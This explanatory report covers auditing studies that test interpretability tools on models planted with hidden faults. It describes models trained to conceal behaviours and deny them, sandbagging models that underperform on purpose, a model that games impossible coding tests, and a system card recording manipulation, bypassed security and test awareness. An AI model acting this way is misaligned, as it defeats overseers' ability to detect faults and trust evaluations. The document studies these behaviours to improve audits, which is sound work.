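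Tests of agents also need many runs. If agents find a fault about 35% of the time, two sets of 16 runs can differ by 30 percentage points by chance. With 896 runs in each set, that margin falls to about 4 points.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

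The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648.

The agent could chat with the model and set its instructions in every configuration, and in one it could do nothing else. Four black-box tools let the agent write the opening words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, have the model continue a piece of raw text, or read conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the model.

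Three more configurations had "scaffolded" versions of the first three tools. In these, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the results at once.

The remaining five tools used the model's internals. Two steered its activations, one towards honesty and the other towards confessing. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, described them in words. The logit lens showed which words an activation would produce if the model stopped at that layer. The last tool used an SAE to list the 50 most active features at each token while the model processed 50 general questions, and left out tokens whose features had no common theme.

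| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Supplying the reply's opening, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool had an uplift of 22.5 points and needed no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on any type of model.

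The internal tools as a group helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

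SAEs did help in one case. The hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy. On a single model, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the researchers picked this example from 56 models. Other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

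The scoring was more generous than a real audit would be, since a platform would not accept a report that listed ten possible faults if nine were wrong. Every model in AuditBench also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often a tool would lead an investigator to report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Why good evidence goes unused

Some tools produced accurate clues that didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

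Agents often didn't use helpful tools, or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text, they never did so. When they could write the opening of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding solved this by generating varied prompts for the agents.

Noisy tools also distracted agents from questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri. They found deference to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agents investigated those.

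Auditors can see a relevant clue and still not form the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE output included a closely related feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. To find the fault, they would have had to give the model an impossible problem and read its code.

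The last explanation is probably the most serious for named features. A moderation auditor who sees a feature for quoted speech still has to work out whether the model wrongly removes quotations, lets through abuse in quotation marks, or does neither.

### Hidden rules in a yes-or-no model

The AuditBench models answer in free text, whereas a moderation classifier makes one decision about each post. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested models closer to a moderation classifier. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields. In one task, a model read a car's colour, price, horsepower and other details and recommended whether to buy it. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields.

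An AI investigator saw ten inputs and a model's answers to them, then had to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. Sometimes it also saw the output of one interpretability tool. When asked for their rule, some models explained the real one, some gave no useful explanation, and some confidently described a false rule based on the wrong fields.

When the model's explanations were true, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, the best input attributions raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. SAE features gave no reliable benefit.

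This is probably because the attributions estimated how much each field affected the decision, while the outputs of most other tools depended mainly on which fields and values were in the input. A feature labelled "black cars" may be active on every black car whether or not the rule uses colour, so an investigator who sees it in a list learns little about the rule.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

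gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (a unit like the bit), that the tool's output adds about the model's decision on a new input, beyond the examples and the model's own explanation. The limit assumes an investigator who uses everything available as well as possible. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. A tool that only repeats what is in the examples can't raise it at all.

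### Hidden bias in medical answers

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested whether internal tools help investigators find bias. They audited 163 model organisms, which are models with a planted fault. Each answered multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases. Some tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients.

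An AI investigator first saw ten of a model's answers. It could then write its own medical cases, and in some runs it could also use SAE features, steering towards honesty, or the Jacobian lens (a refinement of the logit lens). The researchers had the features relabelled using hospital notes so that the labels would suit medical text. Another language model scored how well each final report described the bias, on a scale from 1 to 5.

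All three tools helped investigators find the race bias. They tended to make reports on the age bias worse, and steering lowered the average score there by 0.21. Without the tools, the race bias was already the easiest to find and the age bias was the hardest. When a model gave a biased answer, its written reasoning openly used the patient's race 79% of the time, sex 44%, and age only 9%. The tools therefore helped most where an auditor could have learned about the bias by reading the model's reasoning.

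One failed search shows how a tool can mislead. A patient in one of the cases was taking valproic acid, but the steered model wrote about lithium instead. The investigator began to suspect a link between bipolar disorder and lithium and spent one whole run on it. It did not test the effect of the patient's age in any of the steered runs on that model. Without steering, the investigator had scored at least 3 out of 5 every time.

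The investigators also gave up early. With chat alone, they used an average of 3.4 of their 15 turns. More persistent investigators might have found the age bias through an ordinary counterfactual edit, changing only the patient's age.

### When some of the models are sound

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran an exercise in detecting sandbagging that also counted false alarms. A sandbagging model hides its ability by doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team of researchers supplied five models, two that were sandbagging and three that were not. Another team of three or four people had 160 person-hours in the first phase and 80 in the second to tell them apart. Some of the models had harmless but distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

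In the first phase, the investigators judged only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three sound models was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The investigators may have overstated their confidence because the rules rewarded confident answers. In the second phase, they were allowed to train the models and judged two correctly.

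The researchers studied ten methods, some of them only after the game:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading test transcripts | Missed one sandbagger and cast suspicion on sound models |
| Trying different prompts | Unreliable, with many false alarms |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Unreliable |
| Probes for deception | Pointed to one sandbagger, but harmless habits also set them off |
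| Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | About as useful as probes for deception |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Possibly useful with great effort, but with false alarms |
| SAE features (after the game) | Some promising results, but unclear whether they would have helped |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers |
| Training on answers from other tests | Worked only on the model that sandbagged widely |
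| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement |

The most successful method was therefore a form of training. It was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too. One such model gained 10 points on a science test after training on a single answer, and the investigators still believed it was sandbagging.

Deception probes correctly pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on the result. They had seen double negatives set off the probes in other models and had no good way to correct for this. An auditor with a doubtful feature label would have the same difficulty.

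The researchers already knew which models were sandbagging when they made the SAE findings. They used existing SAEs, built for the Llama model that both sandbaggers came from. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active, which might have made an investigator suspicious. Another feature, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active in Cedar during tests than during ordinary chat. But it wasn't among the most active, so an investigator reading down the list would probably have missed it. Its strength also corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar was underperforming.

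A sound model could have looked equally suspicious. When the researchers ran the original Llama on the same tests, its most active feature was labelled as the assistant explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although Llama hadn't refused anything. They didn't apply SAEs to the three sound models in the game, so they couldn't estimate how often features would have led to a false accusation.

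The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a short summary for a general audience, describes SAEs as useful for identifying sandbagging, but fragile. Taylor and colleagues' more cautious view fits the evidence better. They write that they remain "largely divided" on how useful SAEs would have been during the game.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, August 2026). Their system, CHIVE, runs a language model on prompts mostly from real conversations and looks for surprising responses. An AI investigator then edits the prompt repeatedly and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

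For example, the names of a function's inputs misled Google's Gemma 3 27B. The two inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma wrongly described "max" as the upper limit of the result in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction task. A second AI model, the predictor, read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so that each had a clear right answer.

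Some predictors could also use a tool up to five times. One tool was an activation oracle. Another was a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation directly into a description. The third was an SAE, which listed the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per use. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 predictions about Gemma:

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | SAE features |
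|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the three tools helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The results were similar for a second, smaller model. Allowing more tool calls, showing more tokens, or running automated attempts to improve the instructions overnight made no difference. The researchers had little reason to hope for this result, since some of them had helped develop two of the tools.

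The tools did change the predictors' answers. SAE features changed Claude's answer on 13% of the edits that mattered and 8% of those that didn't, usually towards "no effect". The natural language autoencoder had a similar influence, lowering accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raising it from 74% to 81% on the others, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

To find out why, the researchers examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that had changed a behaviour. The descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they included a causal link between the two for only three edits (0.6%). Checking every token in the conversations, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised the figure to only 1.2%.

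Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. Adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001. The descriptions mostly repeated what a reader could already see. SAE labels are even less likely to state a cause, because each one describes a single feature.

### Are planted faults too easy to read?

The training used to plant faults in AuditBench and similar exercises may leave unusually clear traces. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why tools have done better on planted faults than on natural behaviour. A planted behaviour can appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, which makes it easy to notice. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

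Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily it can be found. They gave small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and made sure that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly to have it, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by learning from another model's responses. Adding the quirk during a more realistic stage of training also tended to make it harder for the oracles to detect.

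These results make success on a planted fault less impressive, but they don't strengthen the case for SAEs. The researchers left SAEs out of their main results because they found "little valid signal" from them. If planted faults are unusually easy to read, SAEs did badly on an easy test.

Wang and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that planting a fault can damage a model and make it harder to interpret. They re-examined 19 models built for *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Some tools may therefore work better on an undamaged model than these exercises suggest, though the correlation doesn't prove that damage was the cause. It also gives little reason to expect SAEs to work better, since it concerned the logit lens.

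### AI investigators and read-only tools

Most of the investigators in these exercises were AI agents, and AuditBench used a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. A better agent might make more use of the same clues. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. But the predictors in CHIVE were much stronger and did no better with features.

It is less clear how human auditors would do. They may know a platform's rules and users better than an agent does, and they can spend several days on one suspicious feature. They can also be misled, as the sandbagging exercise showed. None of these exercises randomly assigned human auditors to work with or without SAE features, so there is no good estimate of how much the features help them.

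Predictors in CHIVE could read activations, but the rules also barred them from editing the prompt or changing anything inside the model, which a careful auditor would do next. This restriction was reasonable because the right answer was the result of an edit, and a predictor who could make that edit would have had nothing to predict. The study therefore tests whether tool outputs alone reveal a cause, and provides little evidence about whether features can suggest a useful experiment.

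Even that second use is open to doubt. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested an explanation for a model's odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without revealing the explanation, and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model gave the published explanation among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time, so an auditor could have got the same ideas by asking a chatbot. But four cases are too few to settle the matter, and an auditor has to notice odd behaviour before asking about it, which a feature list might help with.

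Investigators could ask follow-up questions in both AuditBench and the medical exercise, but SAE features still added little in AuditBench and helped unevenly in the medical exercise. The investigators couldn't ablate a feature to see whether the model's answer changed, which Taylor and colleagues suggest as a way to get stronger evidence from features. It would be a fairer test than any of these to let auditors ablate features inside a moderation classifier, and to include some classifiers with nothing wrong with them.

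### Features in release audits

Developers have started to use named features when they assess new models before release. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, lists SAE features among the tools staff tried in their alignment assessment.

The clearest example from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in its April system card as its most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, an automated search flagged training transcripts in which features were active at the 99th percentile. The search found cases of manipulation and bypassing security, as well as rule-breaking in which features associated with guilt were active.

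Named features helped here in choosing which transcripts to examine. A reader can confirm that a model bypassed a security control by checking what it did, without relying on the feature's label. Showing that an internal state influenced the behaviour requires an intervention, and Anthropic used steering. Destructive actions became more common when it strengthened directions associated with positive emotions and less common when it strengthened those associated with negative emotions.

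However, these emotion directions were a separate tool from the SAE features. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the system card doesn't report both tools together on the episodes that matter most for alignment. The steering results are therefore evidence that the emotion directions affect behaviour, but not that the SAE features are labelled correctly.

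Anthropic also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested but didn't say so. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how researchers searched the activations for this awareness, then suppressed it to study the effect. They had done something similar in 2025 with named features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hua reports that features related to evaluations became active more often over the model's later training, and that the researchers steered the model along those features to test their influence.

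Without interpretability tools, it is hard to check whether a model privately suspects it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues note that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later Claude Mythos 5 mostly present such findings with warnings about how far to trust them. Moderation auditors can usually check their own suspicions about a model more directly, with counterfactual edits.

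## What checks turn a feature finding into audit evidence?

A suspicious feature is evidence of a fault only if faulty models show it more often than sound ones do. An auditor also has to rule out that the finding is due to chance, that the feature is mislabeled, and that it accompanies the errors without causing them. Much of that work is ordinary testing of the model's behavior. Audit rules in the EU and Illinois allow evidence from inside a model but don't require it.

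### How much one feature should count

Suppose a feature labelled "quoted speech" is active on many of the harmless comments that a moderation model removed. The auditor suspects that the model treats quotation itself as a sign of toxicity, perhaps because people in its training data mostly quoted one another during quarrels. How strongly the feature supports this suspicion depends on its likelihood ratio:

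likelihood ratio = share of faulty models with the sign / share of sound models with the sign

odds of a fault after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. The auditor starts with a 5% chance that the model has the fault, and the sign appears in 60% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 30 of the 50 faulty ones and 285 of the 950 sound ones show the sign. A model with the sign therefore has a 30 in 315 chance (9.5%) of being faulty, and a model without it has a 20 in 685 chance (2.9%).

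The table keeps the 60% fixed and changes only how often sound models show the sign.

| Sound models with the sign | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault if the sign is present | Chance of a fault if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 6 | 24% | 2.3% |
| 3% | 20 | 51% | 2.1% |

An alarming feature label is weak evidence until the auditor knows how often models without the suspected problem have a similar feature. In the sandbagging exercise, even the original Llama model had a suspicious-looking feature.

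Nobody appears to have measured these rates for moderation models. An auditor could estimate the lower one by training comparison classifiers on data without the suspected problem and counting how many show the sign. Ten classifiers would be too few, because even if none showed the sign, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, which would make the likelihood ratio only about 2.3. Lowering that upper limit to 3% would take about 100 classifiers, none showing the sign. That may be practical for small classifiers but hardly for large language models.

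Two suspicious features can amount to only one piece of evidence. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2 and they are independent, together they raise the probability from 5% to 17%. If both respond to the same quotation marks, the second adds no information and the probability rises only to 9.5%. SAEs often split one concept into several features, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice.

### False alarms from searching many features

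Auditors usually search thousands of features for any that are unusually active on the model's errors. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of them related to the errors. If the auditor tests each one independently with a 1% false positive rate, about 164 will pass by chance. Each will have a readable label, and some of those labels will seem to explain the errors convincingly.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, an auditor would accept a feature only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong by chance) were below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. This threshold is strict enough to discard many real but modest effects.

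The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the features the auditor keeps. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which

p_k ≤ (k / m) × q,

where q is the share of false alarms the auditor will tolerate. Everything up to that position stays on the list. With q at 10%, the 100th feature needs a p-value of about 0.0006, a limit some 200 times looser than Bonferroni's.

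The auditor can also test findings on held-out data, meaning comments that played no part in the search. If the auditor retests the 164 false alarms on new comments at the same 1% level, only one or two should survive. The new comments should come from different discussions, because replies in one thread tend to repeat the same words. Even then, they can't correct a mistake that runs through the whole archive. For example, if the human raters consistently misjudged quotations, new comments labelled by the same raters would confirm the false finding.

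*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests another correction on a small language model. The method gives each feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy with similar statistical relationships to the other features but no link to the right answers. A feature passes only if it predicts the answers much better than its copy. On 4,096 sentences from film reviews, 129 of 512 features passed at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them might be false.

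Some of the three quarters of features that failed the test may have real but weak effects, although Enkhbayar concludes that they are noise or spurious correlations. The search also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so it would probably have left out any feature for a rare trigger. The features that passed predict whether people rated a review positive, which doesn't show that the model uses them for anything.

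Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if the method itself finds patterns where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses seemed to find social emotions in a dead fish. The paper warns that the problem Heap and colleagues found with SAEs on random networks also affects probes, attributions and even causal analyses, and it recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

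One easy check is to shuffle which comments count as errors and rerun the whole search. If the shuffled search produces nearly as many features with equally persuasive labels, the original list is weak evidence. The audit report should also state how many features the auditor examined, because a reader can't judge one striking feature without knowing whether it came from a list of 20 or 16,384.

### Testing the "quoted speech" feature

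If the "quoted speech" finding still holds after these corrections, the auditor can check the feature in five steps, starting with the label. The results below are invented.

One check is to test the feature's label on new texts. Suppose a feature is labeled as responding to quotation. The auditor collects 200 new comments that quote someone and 200 equally rude ones that don't, choosing them without looking at the feature's activity. The feature is active on 150 of the comments with quotations and 8 of those without. The label is therefore roughly right, although the feature misses a quarter of the quotations. If the feature had also been active on 140 of the comments without quotations, "rude words" would have been a better label. This check can rule out a badly wrong label, but it doesn't show that the feature affects the model's output.

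**Auditors can make counterfactual edits**, such as changing the harmless comment *The mayor said "we have no money", which is just lazy* to *The mayor said they had no money, which is just lazy*. The model removes 60 of 200 such comments in their original form and 15 after the edit. A control edit that leaves the quotation alone, such as changing the day of the week, reduces removals only to 58. These results rule out the topic, the writer's general style and editing itself as the main causes. People should check the edits because rewriting can disturb other features, as Dugan and colleagues found when they tested labels by paraphrase.

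The edits raise the odds of a fault much more than the feature did. Suppose a drop this large would occur in 90% of models with the fault and 1% of sound ones. If this evidence is independent of the feature, the probability of a fault rises from 9.5% to about 90%. The feature's main contribution was the idea for the edit. How often features supply ideas that auditors would otherwise miss has to be measured, and the uplift measured so far has been small.

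The auditor ablates the feature (switches it off) and reruns the 60 removed comments. The model now allows 35 of them. Switching off other features of similar strength instead makes it allow an average of two, and using the SAE's reconstruction without any ablation makes it allow one. These comparisons show that the feature doesn't merely accompany the errors and that damage from the SAE doesn't explain the change. If ablation had changed nothing, the edits would still have shown a real fault, but the model would have been recognising quotations in some other way. In that case, the auditor should report the fault without mentioning the feature.

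There is good evidence that auditors shouldn't skip this step. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether statistics from ordinary prompts could predict the effect of ablating a feature, using features from four combinations of language model and SAE on eleven tasks. Predictions based on how the output varied with a feature's activity got the direction right in only 17–35% of the cases where ablation had an effect. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, were right in 91–97%.

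The lower figures don't mean that correlations usually point the wrong way. The statistical predictor used only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature active only earlier in the prompt. This probably accounts for some of the failures. But Guo and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Ordinary prompts move the activations only in certain directions, and an ablation may move them in another. Two models could therefore give identical answers on every observed prompt but respond in opposite ways to the ablation.

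In one of the researchers' examples, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

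A gradient estimate needs only one backward pass through the model per prompt, so an auditor could use it to choose which of several thousand features to ablate. Sets of features chosen this way had larger average ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation. But the estimate describes the effect of small changes, and it failed for a full ablation of Antoun and colleagues' French feature, so the auditor would still need to ablate the chosen features.

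The auditor next measures the error rate in live traffic, because the 200 comments in the earlier steps may be unlike what people usually post. The auditor draws 1,000 random live comments that contain quotation marks, including removed ones, and has people judge them without seeing the model's decisions. The model removed 40 comments that these people judged harmless. That is 4% of the sample, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, compared with 1% in a similar sample without quotation marks. On a site with 50,000 such comments a day, that means between 1,400 and 2,600 wrongful removals a day. This step shows whether the fault is common enough to matter. Sampling by quotation marks instead of by the feature also includes quotations that the feature misses.

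After the platform retrains the model on more examples of harmless quotation, the auditor repeats the edits and the live sample. The auditor uses comments the platform has never seen, because the retraining may have corrected little beyond the old test cases. The auditor also tests abusive comments placed inside quotation marks. If the model now misses 25% of them, up from 10%, the platform has replaced one fault with another.

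The old feature is unreliable evidence about the retrained model because the auditor's SAE learned its features from the earlier version's activations. If the "quoted speech" feature is now inactive, the new model may represent quotations differently. Before repeating the ablation, the auditor would have to check that the SAE reproduces the new model's activations well, and might have to train a new one.

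### Who gets to look inside

These checks need different kinds of access. An auditor can run the edits just by submitting comments and reading the decisions. The label test and the ablation require access to the model's activations. The live sample requires the platform's records, because outsiders can't see what the platform removed.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have three kinds of access. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documents and the company's own test results.

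They argue that auditors with only black-box access have little chance of finding a backdoor and can't study an output filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. Gradients make the search for harmful inputs much more efficient, retraining can reveal abilities a model doesn't normally show, and training data can help trace a bias to its source.

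This is a strong case for access, but little of it depends on named features. Casper and colleagues mention SAEs only briefly, as one recent attempt to understand models more fully. Their main interpretability example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than sample conversations. This test would seldom clear a moderation model of bias, because the model's activations usually do contain the identity terms in a comment.

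*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the actual system behaves. The paper calls the results guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice, which is too strong if a model detects that it is being tested or a platform changes the model without notice. It also doesn't settle when auditors need deeper access. For a feature finding, the two papers' positions are compatible, since an auditor needs internal access to test the feature and black-box access to show that the fault affects users.

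One objection to going further is the time and money it takes. Labels are easy to get, but an auditor also needs someone who can train or check an SAE and run a model's layers separately. That work leaves less time for behavioural tests. If the platform insists on supervised work at its offices, travel and waiting add to the expense.

Companies also worry that leaks could expose trade secrets or help people misuse a model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses remotely on the company's servers without copying the weights, perhaps after developing the analyses on a mock version of the model. They acknowledge that this option still needs research, since an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal numbers. Auditors could also work on site, as more than 300 nuclear inspectors from about 80 countries do for the International Atomic Energy Agency.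 Contracts could require confidentiality, as in financial auditing.

In moderation, publishing a list of features could help people evade the model. Rewriters who saw which features were active in Dugan and colleagues' detector evaded it more easily. An auditor can put the feature list in a confidential annex and still publish the error rates.

Dependence on the audited company is harder to avoid. If the platform supplies the SAE and its labels, the auditor is reading the platform's own description of its model. Different training runs produce different features, so a platform could train several SAEs and hand over the one whose features look least damaging. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can also be tampered with so that it changes a model's behaviour while several usual quality measures change little. Auditors can reduce the problem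 by training their own SAE, or at least by writing new labels and testing a random sample of them. They should also send the same comments to their copy of the model and to the live service to check that the decisions match.

### What audit rules ask for

The European Commission's regulation on audits under the Digital Services Act requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient and, in the auditor's professional judgment, reliable. It doesn't rank internal evidence above or below other kinds, and its rules on access and methods don't mention weights or activations. The duty to give auditors access to algorithmic systems and testing environments could reasonably cover both, though a platform might dispute this.

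Several of the checks above match what the regulation asks for. Samples must be representative, and the report must justify their size. Auditors assessing a platform's risk-reduction measures must compare the situation before and after those measures. The regulation's examples of tests include independently reproducing accuracy figures, adversarial testing, and tests on live systems. The platform may not influence the auditor's choice of methods, and an error in the testing environment it provides counts as a misstatement. A firm that built the platform's feature tools would probably have a conflict of interest in auditing the same system.

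Auditors must always test the platform's internal controls and analyse its compliance, including the algorithmic systems involved. They have to run further tests only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or think the tests necessary. A feature may fit most naturally into the audit at this point, since a suspicious one could help give an auditor the reasonable doubts that make further tests compulsory. The test results would then support the conclusion.

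The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives regulators more explicit access. *Article 92*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, explains that the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) states that the access the Commission requests may include weights, source code, and the ability to inspect and change a model's state while it is running. That would be enough to ablate a feature. The Commission may also order the company to switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators examined.

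These powers belong to the Commission and the independent experts it appoints, not to auditors a platform hires. They could apply to a general-purpose language model that a platform uses as a moderator, but not to a small classifier built only to score comments. The regulation allows internal access where it suits the evaluation's purpose, but does not require evaluators to use it.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual independent audits from 2028. The otherwise similar laws in California and New York do not, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It addresses catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it does not cover wrongly removed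 comments.

The Illinois audit examines whether a developer has complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. It doesn't require the auditor to test a model or its features. The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" and describe the methods and information used, which allows for internal evidence. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions would make even the label test difficult, because it involves recording which of hundreds of new texts activate the feature.
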